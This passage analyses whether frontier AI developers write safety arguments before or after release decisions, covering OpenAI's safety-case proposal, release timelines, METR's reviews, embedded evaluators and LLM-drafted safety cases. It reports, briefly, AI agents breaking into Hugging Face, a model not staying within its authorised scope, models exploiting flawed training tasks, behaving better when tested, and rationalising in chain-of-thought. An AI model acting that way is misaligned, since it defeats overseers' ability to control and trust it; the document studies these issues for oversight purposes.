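OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed a much earlier deadline, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

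The guidelines cover technical safeguards, the management of training runs and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the safeguards. Under the guidelines, developers should check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit them. They should also use partly trained models to attack their own test environments and find gaps, and keep records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

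Senior managers would have to approve the safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家 lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

This would be much better than writing the argument at launch, because OpenAI could still change the tasks, grading and containment. A veto also gives the head of safety the authority that Provan and colleagues found safety professionals often lack. But everyone with a veto on that list works for the company, and the head of research may want the run to succeed. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff to the list.

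The proposal still leaves out some important decisions. It covers only RL, so a developer could write an excellent safety case for a model whose pretraining data it had never justified. It also applies before a run continues, when the company may already have started the run, and starting again costs more with every week of training.

thezvi's outline of the guidelines includes dissents, in which staff explain in advance how the run might go wrong, and an account of the remaining risks. It does not mention a comparison with other ways of training the model, which an ALARP demonstration would need. Dissenters could fill part of that gap by naming a safer method, provided the managers had to answer them. thezvi doubted that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but thought the company would be far ahead of current practice if it did so.

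OpenAI has since put parts of the proposal into practice. It resumed frontier RL training on 1 October without internet access, and in November it said it had introduced safety cases. The Russian news site The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that any research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety justification.

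That rule puts the justification before the work, but it could encourage the sort of paperwork that safety researchers call clutter. If staff submitted 1,000 jobs a week and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 167 hours, enough work for four full-time employees. The company would be tempted to use templates. Templates may be enough for routine jobs, as long as reviewers have time left for the unusual ones. The share of jobs that reviewers reject or change would help outsiders judge whether the approvals affect anything.

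By December OpenAI was proposing that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass an agreed limit on capability. InfoCom reports that OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If the limits relied too heavily on perplexity, a model could become considerably more capable without its developer having to write a new argument.

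## What AI releases since 2024 show about the order of decision and argument

Outsiders can roughly date the decision, the evidence, the document and the release for some recent AI models, so they can check whether the argument came last.

| Model | Decision | Evidence | Document | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Leaders set a launch date in May 2024 | Tests reportedly squeezed into a week | Statement that no risk was above "medium" | May 2024 |
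| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Release an experimental version first | Safety tests of unknown date | Model card, 16 April 2025 | March 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Adopt stricter safeguards as a precaution | Anthropic was not sure the model needed them | Security standard amended, 14 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Restrict access, August and September 2026 | A break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, and its own assessment | "Critical" classification, 1 September | From 3 September |
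| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Shelve the model, September 2026 | Internal tests | Press report, 28 September | None |

### Launches that came before the tests or the document

Some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressed to hurry through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks on GPT-4o because the company's leaders had already fixed the launch date, according to three unnamed people in a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal. Before the tests began, OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* gives the time allowed as one week. OpenAI replied that its testing was thorough, according to Windows Central, though a member of its preparedness team admitted that the schedule was tight.

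A party invitation proves little, since a company can cancel a party. Companies also have to plan launches in advance, and OpenAI might have learned enough from earlier versions of the model to need only a short final check. It is unclear whether a bad result would have delayed the launch.

Suppose a reader is 70% confident that a model is adequate, and adequate models always pass testing. If a full round of tests catches 80% of inadequate models and the company always delays models that fail, a pass raises the reader's confidence to 92%. If a rushed round catches only half of inadequate models, a pass raises it to 82%. If the company runs the rushed round and would also launch half of the models that fail, the reader should be only 76% confident on seeing a launch. The accounts of GPT-4o are good evidence that testing was rushed, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would have ignored a failure,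 because nobody has reported one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent violation of promises made to the American government and at international summits. Google published a card dated 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager". In August, British lawmakers sent a letter accusing the company of breaking commitments it had signed in 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

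Google said the release was experimental and meant to gather feedback before the full launch, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. It also said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was already generally available and had no card either. Calling a publicly available model experimental also does not protect anyone from a dangerous answer.

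Google made its statement about testing after the release, so the statement does not show when the tests were done. If they were complete by March, Google had its evidence in time and only published it late, which would be a broken promise about transparency rather than a post hoc justification. The delay may have been routine. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that Google will publish a detailed technical report only after the model series is generally available. On that schedule, outsiders cannot criticise the argument until customers are already using the model.

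### Criteria changed near a decision

A developer can also have its argument ready on time by changing what it has to prove. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards a model needs, and its ASL-3 safeguards include a standard for protecting the model's weights from theft. This standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to the policy to extend that exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

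Anthropic described the amendment as minor and explained why it was using ASL-3. It had decided that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these protections, but expected a later model to need them. It therefore launched Opus 4 under the stricter level before it was sure that it had to, which let it practise. This is a good reason for adopting ASL-3 early, but it does not explain why the footnote had to change that month.

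The dates fit two explanations. Anthropic may have found that it could not protect the weights from certain employees and lowered the standard to match. Or its staff may have noticed, while preparing to apply the standard for the first time, that the wording covered people it was never meant to cover. An auditor could choose between these explanations by checking whether the security in place on launch day would have passed under the old footnote. If it would have, the change did not matter much. Outsiders cannot check this, because a company has to keep the details of its security secret.

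In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy made a much larger change by dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that, under the new version, the company would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. That condition reflects the familiar argument that a careful developer achieves little by pausing while its competitors continue.

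Earlier that month Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. The assessments had become more subjective than it liked, so it had also committed to writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic withdrew the pledge while it was having difficulty showing that its models had not crossed the threshold, but this does not prove that the difficulty caused the withdrawal.

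The pledge had been useful because it stated in advance what would make Anthropic stop. Without it, Anthropic can publish a longer and more candid risk argument and carry on regardless of the conclusion. But assessors are under pressure to find that a model has not crossed a threshold when crossing it would stop the business, so they may be franker if less depends on their answer. Anthropic also delayed some of its training later in 2026, though no pledge required it to.

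Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Announcing these changes in the report is better than leaving readers to discover them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects any leading developer to change or find a way round a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects developers to be cautious when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. If he is right, managers decide according to what they think of the model and adjust the threshold to fit. He would rather they honoured a threshold even when they thought the case should not count.

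### The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1

OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 are better evidence for the developers. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It classified the model as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

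Two days would be very little time to design restrictions, but OpenAI had given its warning almost four weeks before the release. The assessment changed who could use the model and for what, but it came too late to influence how OpenAI trained the model. Nobody outside the company knows whether a worse result would have stopped the release.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been authorised to work in (Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The company had already paid to train the model. This is the clearest case since 2024 of a developer's own tests stopping a planned release, and it gives readers some reason to put more weight on the results when the next OpenAI model passes such tests.

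But both decisions came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Other developers and OpenAI itself then disclosed similar misbehaviour. California's attorney general later sued, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted by ITPro. No court has yet tested that claim, but by September a manager at OpenAI who wanted to release a model that went beyond its instructions would have had to consider how to explain the release to journalists and prosecutors.

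The tests and the break-in probably both contributed to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1. OpenAI knew what was wrong with the model only because of the tests, but its managers might have decided that the fault was tolerable if the break-in had not happened. Too few releases are on record to separate the two effects. Evidence of whether OpenAI still withholds models after a year without an embarrassing incident would help.

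OpenAI proposed formal safety cases only on the day the shelving became public, so they could not have led to the decision to shelve. A bad test result can stop a release even if no one has written a structured argument.

A document prepared for the launch would not have prevented the July incident either. Outside testers have usually received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Such tests also reveal little about the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may behave better if it recognises that someone is testing it.

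### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read several of its risk reports, often unredacted. METR's published reviews are the best outside evidence of how good a developer's written arguments are. They also show when the developer made those arguments.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assesses a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. Customers had been using Opus 4 since May. Anthropic called the report a pilot, and a company trying out a new kind of document has to start with existing models. Anthropic also intended the argument to apply to some future models, for which it would have come before release.

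The same thing happened with Claude Opus 4.6. METR received a report dated 11 February 2026 and published its review on 12 March. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have distorted the alignment assessment, and noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

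Part of METR's confidence therefore came from evidence that did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. The value of that evidence depends on how quickly a dangerous model's behavior would reveal the danger. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is seriously misaligned. If such a model had an 80% chance of causing a major incident in its first few weeks, the absence of one in that time would reduce the 5% to about 1%. If the chance were only 20%, as it might be for a model that hid its aims, the 5% would fall to about 4%. Either way, anyone judging the original decision should use the 5% estimate.

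METR had a different objection to the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The danger is that AI systems might speed up the development of more powerful ones until nobody can control the risks. METR's reviewers questioned Anthropic's use of a survey in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), because their own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. They also thought the argument overlooked a large acceleration that might come before AI could do the research alone.

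METR published that review in May. It applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Anthropic already had a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview. By the time reviews of the August report appeared in October and November, Anthropic had finished training two more models, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. With a new model every month or two, a three-month review will usually describe one that the company has already surpassed.

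The reviews led to changes in the documents. METR reviewed two versions of the report on Opus 4.6, and two of the section on automated research, because Anthropic was revising its text. METR's staff also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, received answers, and read a draft of an internal critique (METR (2026)). Anthropic had already decided to release Opus 4.6, so none of this could change that decision. The August report covered an unreleased model, so outside criticism of it could still affect a release, though not the model's use inside the company.

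The sharpest disagreement was over whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. After reading her colleagues' findings, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

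Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

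That is 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure the effect of AI on research so precisely. METR later estimated the speed-up in the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores at 1.9, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. This is a different quantity, but the range gives some idea of the uncertainty. An ALARP reviewer would be suspicious of a result so close to a limit. The innocent explanation is that the acceleration was rising steadily and had to be just below two at some point. Even so, the company gave the public a firm answer, "not yet by a factor of 2", to a question on which it had private doubts.

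Most readers cannot check who was right. For METR's fuller study, which took 11 weeks, Anthropic provided unreleased benchmark scores and interviews with its researchers. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions as commercially necessary and said they avoided giving other developers a guide to going faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

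His second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But withholding it means that the public has to trust METR instead of judging the argument itself. METR's conclusion still has some credibility because, as thezvi notes, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### Embedded evaluators since September

On 12 September 2026, while METR was still working on that study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. An evaluator who is present while staff plan a model could see whether they write the safety argument before or after the decision, which a reader of the final report can only guess.

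The companies and the evaluators then disagreed about who would control what the evaluators published. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

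Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without approval, subject to limited redactions for such things as customer data and model architecture details.

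These terms are an improvement, but a METR review of another part of the August report, published five days later, still came under the older rules. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said they had worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers who see only the reviews a company allowed cannot tell whether it blocked others.

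OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi objects that the assessors cannot see the company's internal messages and can talk only to certain staff. METR's study is also narrower than the broad survey of misalignment it had proposed.

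His most relevant objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers and that the models have not tried to do so during internal use. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six. Disproving one of those claims would be valuable, but Apollo could confirm all four without learning when OpenAI decided to release anything.

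Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an initial six-week study of the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to run a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how test results affect release decisions. If Transluce could compare the dates of those results with the dates on which managers committed to a launch, it could show directly, for at least a few models, whether managers made the decision before they had the results.

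Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right, an employee who has read about the dismissals may hesitate to tell an evaluator that the launch date was set before the safety argument was written.

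*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. No evaluator has yet reported that its findings delayed or stopped a release under the September pledges. The arrangements are only weeks old, so this is not yet evidence that they have failed.

### Drafts and abandoned models that outsiders never see

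These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. The public learned about GPT-4o because employees complained, and about GPT-6.1 because a newspaper found out. A good process leaves less evidence than a bad one, because when a safety team persuades managers to change a training plan at an early meeting, there may be nothing to report.

Suppose a developer plans 40 releases and its assessments change 20 of them. If outsiders hear about only two of those changes, and about haste in six of the other releases, they will conclude from these eight cases that assessments change a quarter of releases, when the true share is half. Outsiders can also overestimate the share. If the company publicises all 20 changes and employees are too frightened to reveal more than one rushed release, outsiders will conclude that assessments change 95% of releases.

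The same gap exists within a single report. Outsiders know that Anthropic's private estimate was less certain than its public one only because METR read both. METR also learned of three unreleased models from 2026 and one from 2022, which it calls by code names. Anthropic may have held them back because they were unsafe, unfinished, or more useful to it for its own research. These reasons have quite different implications, and outsiders can't tell which applies just from knowing that the models weren't released.

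An evaluator inside the company could correct some of this bias by keeping a list of every model for which managers set a launch date, including those never released. The evaluator would record when each model's test results arrived and whether the date or the terms of release then changed. The company could keep the names and technical details secret and still let the evaluator publish the totals. The list would have to start when managers first propose a launch, since a list compiled afterwards would leave out forgotten plans.

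## Safety arguments drafted by language models

A language model can draft a preliminary safety analysis in minutes, while people may need several months to write a large safety case. A company that has already chosen its design can therefore get a justification for it with almost no effort. But engineers could also quickly draft an argument for every option before choosing one, so these tools could make post hoc justification either more or less common.

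### How a model drafts the argument

A language model drafts a safety argument in much the same steps as a human author. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang went through these steps by hand before trying a model. They wrote a safety case for the component of an open-source self-driving system that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move.

The researchers began with a hazard analysis, listing five functions of the software and putting the word "wrongly" in front of each to find ways it could fail. They also listed seven driving situations and arrived at four safety goals, such as preventing collisions at junctions. Then they filled in argument patterns, which are reusable templates with blanks for the details of a particular system. They gave the 16 resulting documents to a language model to re-create the safety case. They thought combining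 human expertise with a model was promising. But people had already found the hazards, so the model's task was easier than writing a safety case from nothing.

In other experiments, the model also searches a company's files for evidence or looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claims. The table shows how a company might use all these steps to defend layout C at the invented chemical plant.

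| Step | What the model might write | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | Fire, explosion, loss of the control room | It omits a hazard that the plant's documents never mention |
| Argument pattern | "The risk is ALARP because every safer option is grossly disproportionate" | The template already contains the conclusion |
| Filled-in claims | "Moving the control room would slow the response to alarms" | Nobody at the company ever gave this reason |
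| Evidence links | A reference to the QRA | The QRA does not support the claim |
| Challenges | "The reinforced wall may not withstand the largest explosion" | It overlooks the solvent that cannot burn |

### Early experiments

In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), Sivakumar and colleagues asked the model 19 questions about Goal Structuring Notation, which presents an argument as a diagram, and compared the safety cases it generated with two published ones. Odu and colleagues then had models fill in argument patterns, and *SmartGSN* (2024) describes their online tool for managing the results. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to look for defeaters, or reasons an argument might fail, in two case studies and found the model potentially useful to human analysts.

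Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 14 works of this kind for NASA to find out whether scientific evidence supported the enthusiasm for the idea. That enthusiasm had reached the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose roadmap for AI safety suggested that software could generate certification documents automatically.

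Graydon and Lehman found that only eight of the works they reviewed described a test of effectiveness, and none of the tests persuaded them. Some researchers had quizzed models on rules that anyone can find in online manuals. Others had checked whether a model could reproduce a published argument, which it might have seen in training. The published arguments were also small academic examples, with little of the detail that certifying an aircraft requires. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown that models could write full safety arguments in any field. They added that supervising a model differs from writing an argument, and that nobody knew how well people supervise models in this work.

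### Missing links and missing evidence

In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) compared two collections of assurance cases written by GPT-4o with human versions. They report that GPT-4o recovered 99% of the points in the human versions in one collection and 75% in the other. It did worse at connecting the points, with its links between claims and support scoring 0.18 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

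Both results have limitations. The published method sets no minimum similarity for two points to count as a match, so the first result may be partly due to GPT-4o writing enough points to pair up. The original drafts contained no links, and the researchers had GPT-4o infer them afterwards. Still, a weakness in linking would matter in an ALARP demonstration, where a true statement about the reinforced wall may not help justify rejecting a safer solvent.

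The same study trained software to distinguish model-written cases from human ones, and the software scored 0.94 out of 1. That score may be less impressive than it sounds, because the collection contained 217 cases by GPT-4o and only 46 by people. If the test used the same mixture and the score measured how well the software found the model's cases, labelling every case as model-written would have scored about 0.90.

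An industrial trial shows more about how models handle evidence. Catalink, a Cypriot company, makes a system that monitors rural areas for wildfires, and European cybersecurity law lets the company assess its own product. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) gave a model access to Catalink's technical documents. The model searched the documents repeatedly and wrote 70 assurance cases covering seven legal requirements.

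The cases contained 356 pieces of evidence, of which 49 (about 14%) had no link to a source document. The researchers regard these gaps as useful because they may show where the company's documentation is incomplete. A visible gap is also better than an invented reference. But the count doesn't measure whether the linked documents support the claims.

A smaller model, trained in the same study to judge whether each claim followed from its evidence, was right 88% of the time on a test of no more than 30 pairs. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be from about 70% to 95%. The model checked only whether the text was consistent. The Nimrod safety case stated that the dry bay had a fire suppression system, which implies that a fire there could be put out. A consistency check could approve that inference even though the bay had no such system.

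### Whether reviewers notice the flaws

A company could ask another model to review the draft. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models review four human-written cases, producing 960 reviews. In the case for an infusion pump, nothing supported the claim that the pump was protected against overdose. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both identified this gap, but Gemini also wrongly reported that a second claim lacked evidence.

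All four models sometimes made things up, for example by citing parts of the argument that did not exist. They also did not consistently notice when authors had marked a claim as unfinished, the sort of gap that people missed in the Nimrod's hazard log. The models' ratings agreed with one another about as often as chance would predict. They did better with step-by-step instructions, and newer models may do better still, but Yu and colleagues concluded that people had to refine the reviews.

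Human experts may also disagree about how well a challenge to a safety argument is explained. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, studied 171 model-written challenges to safety arguments for a car's cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored how well each challenge explained what was wrong, where and why. On the "why" part, they gave the same score to 42 of the 75 cruise-control challenges (56%), slightly below the 57% expected by chance.

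The experts agreed that nearly all of those explanations were at least relevant, since each expert gave the lowest score only once. They disagreed about which ones were specific and reasonable rather than generic. A company with 171 challenges and time to investigate only 20 may therefore choose a different 20 depending on which expert it asks.

A plausible explanation can also mislead people and models alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a real bug in an Android driver that both a model-based filter and human reviewers had missed. A nearby check in the code seemed to make the input safe, so a model could cite it to dismiss the warning, but a negative number supplied by a user could still cause an overflow. The analyst defending layout C could similarly dismiss an explosion by citing a wall without checking whether it protects against that explosion.

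### When effort is no longer a signal

A long safety argument used to be some evidence that people had thought about the hazards. Yu and colleagues mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. A company that had not thought about its hazards might have struggled to write so much, or might have found a problem while trying.

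Suppose 70% of companies have thought their hazards through, and that 95% of those companies and half of the others can write a coherent argument by hand. A regulator who receives a coherent argument can then be 82% confident that the company has done the thinking. If a language model lets 99% of both groups produce one, the regulator can be only 70% confident, the same as before receiving it.

This signal was never very reliable. The Nimrod safety case took years of work and still contained basic errors about the aircraft. Losing the signal may even help if it makes regulators read more closely.

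Graydon and Lehman doubt that the tools can save much money without making safety worse. Thinking is the hard part of writing a safety argument, and they think a company cannot automate it. A model can save engineers some typing, but a company that saves far more work than that may have skipped some of the thinking.

Making safety arguments easier to write also shifts work to reviewers. In an invented example, a regulator has five reviewers who each work 200 days a year, and a careful review takes 20 days.

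| | Arguments written by hand | Arguments drafted by models |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments submitted each year | 40 | 400 |
| Reviewer days available | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arguments that can get a careful review | all 40 | 50 |
| Days for each argument if reviewers read them all | 25 | 2.5 |

If the reviewers read everything, they have two and a half days for each argument. For a 500-page case, that is less than two and a half minutes a page, with no time to open the supporting documents. If they review carefully, they can read only 50 arguments, and the other 350 go unread. Choosing the 50 at random would at least give every company a one in eight chance of a proper review.

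American agencies face a similar problem if they use models to write regulations. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) recommends rigorous review by agency staff, with procedures to ensure that it happens. For safety arguments, a regulator could limit how many pages a company may submit, or require a named engineer to answer questions about the argument without notes. The answers would restore some of the lost signal, because the engineer would have to think the argument through beforehand even if a model wrote the document.

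### Why a model may rationalise

A safety case usually states its conclusion first, such as "the system is acceptably safe", and then supports it. If an engineer asks a language model to fill in the support, the easiest way to comply is to find reasons that fit the conclusion. The model may do so even if the evidence is against the conclusion, because its training makes it good at producing plausible text.

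Models can produce one-sided reasoning even when nobody asks for a particular answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions in the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one correct answer was yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

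In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it often answered no again, on the grounds that the comparison made little sense for places on different continents. Someone who saw only one of these arguments might find it reasonable.

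A pair counted only if the model was right much more often on one version than on the other, and its errors matched its general bias towards yes or no on that type of question.

| Model | Share of pairs with such contradictory reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
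| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest figure represents only two pairs, so this particular fault had almost disappeared in the best models tested. The researchers had not established that the models settled on an answer first and then found reasons for it, because changing the order of the question might have led a model to recall different facts. But they found traces of the lean towards yes or no inside the models before the reasoning began, which supports the view that the answer came first.

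The low rates may not apply to safety arguments. They come from questions with known answers, where nobody wanted a particular answer, whereas an engineer may tell a model to defend layout C. Gross disproportion also has no agreed threshold, so a model can change its standard between two arguments without contradicting any known fact.

Another test is whether the reasoning affects the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), researchers cut a model's reasoning short and asked for its answer. If the answer was the same as with the full reasoning, the part they removed was probably post hoc. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models had strong beliefs about a question, they mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning. A prompt that states the required conclusion could plausibly have a similar effect.

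An engineer can test a drafting tool in much the same way, by multiplying the number of deaths that layout B prevents by ten and asking the tool again to justify rejecting B. The change lowers B's ratio of cost to benefit from 2.5 to 0.25. If the tool still produces a confident justification, its output is not evidence that rejecting B was right. A better prompt would be to ask whether the company should build B.

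### Models as critics

The same tools could make it easier to find a safer option before the company commits to a design. A company could use a model to look for safer layouts instead of hiring an independent team. It would give the model the information available at concept selection, without saying which layout it prefers. The results might include the non-flammable solvent that the design team left off its list. Engineers would still have to check that the solvent worked.

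Some evidence from other fields suggests that models notice things people miss. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that models flagged studies that researchers had wrongly handled when selecting papers for a review, and whose evidence might otherwise have been lost. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models looked for errors in cancer research papers. GPT-5 found three errors that a human appraiser had missed, but only one of the four that the appraiser had found. Two other models reported errors that they had invented or distorted. A model is therefore more useful as an additional critic than as a replacement for the human one.

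It also matters whether the engineer or the model drafts first. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start from a model's draft spend most of their time checking what is in it and think less about what it omits. They may also doubt a hazard they noticed if the model's draft left it out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

Siddique illustrates this with an engineer who would find 85% of the hazards alone and a model that would find 65%. If the model drafts first and the managers cut the engineer's time by 40%, together they find 68%. If the engineer works first and the model then looks for gaps, they find 90%. These are assumed values, not measurements. The comparison is also uneven, because it cuts the engineer's time only when the model goes first. Applying Siddique's assumptions equally gives a different picture:

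| Order of work (illustrative) | Full time | 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Model drafts, then engineer reviews | 70% | 68% |
| Engineer analyses, then model challenges | 90% | 67% |

Having the engineer draft the safety argument before the model critiques it is much better if the company allows enough time, but the advantage disappears if the company cuts the schedule. A company that adopts a model mainly to save time may therefore lose the benefit of using it as a critic.

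Models could also compare an argument with dated records. A reviewer with 10,000 emails, drawings and purchase orders could ask a model to find everything about the control room, then check whether the company ordered the room's foundations before the register recorded a choice. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of software documentation, found that models worked best on well-defined tasks with evidence people could check, and were least suitable for judging intent. A model can therefore find the purchase order, but a person should decide whether the later register entry was meant to mislead.

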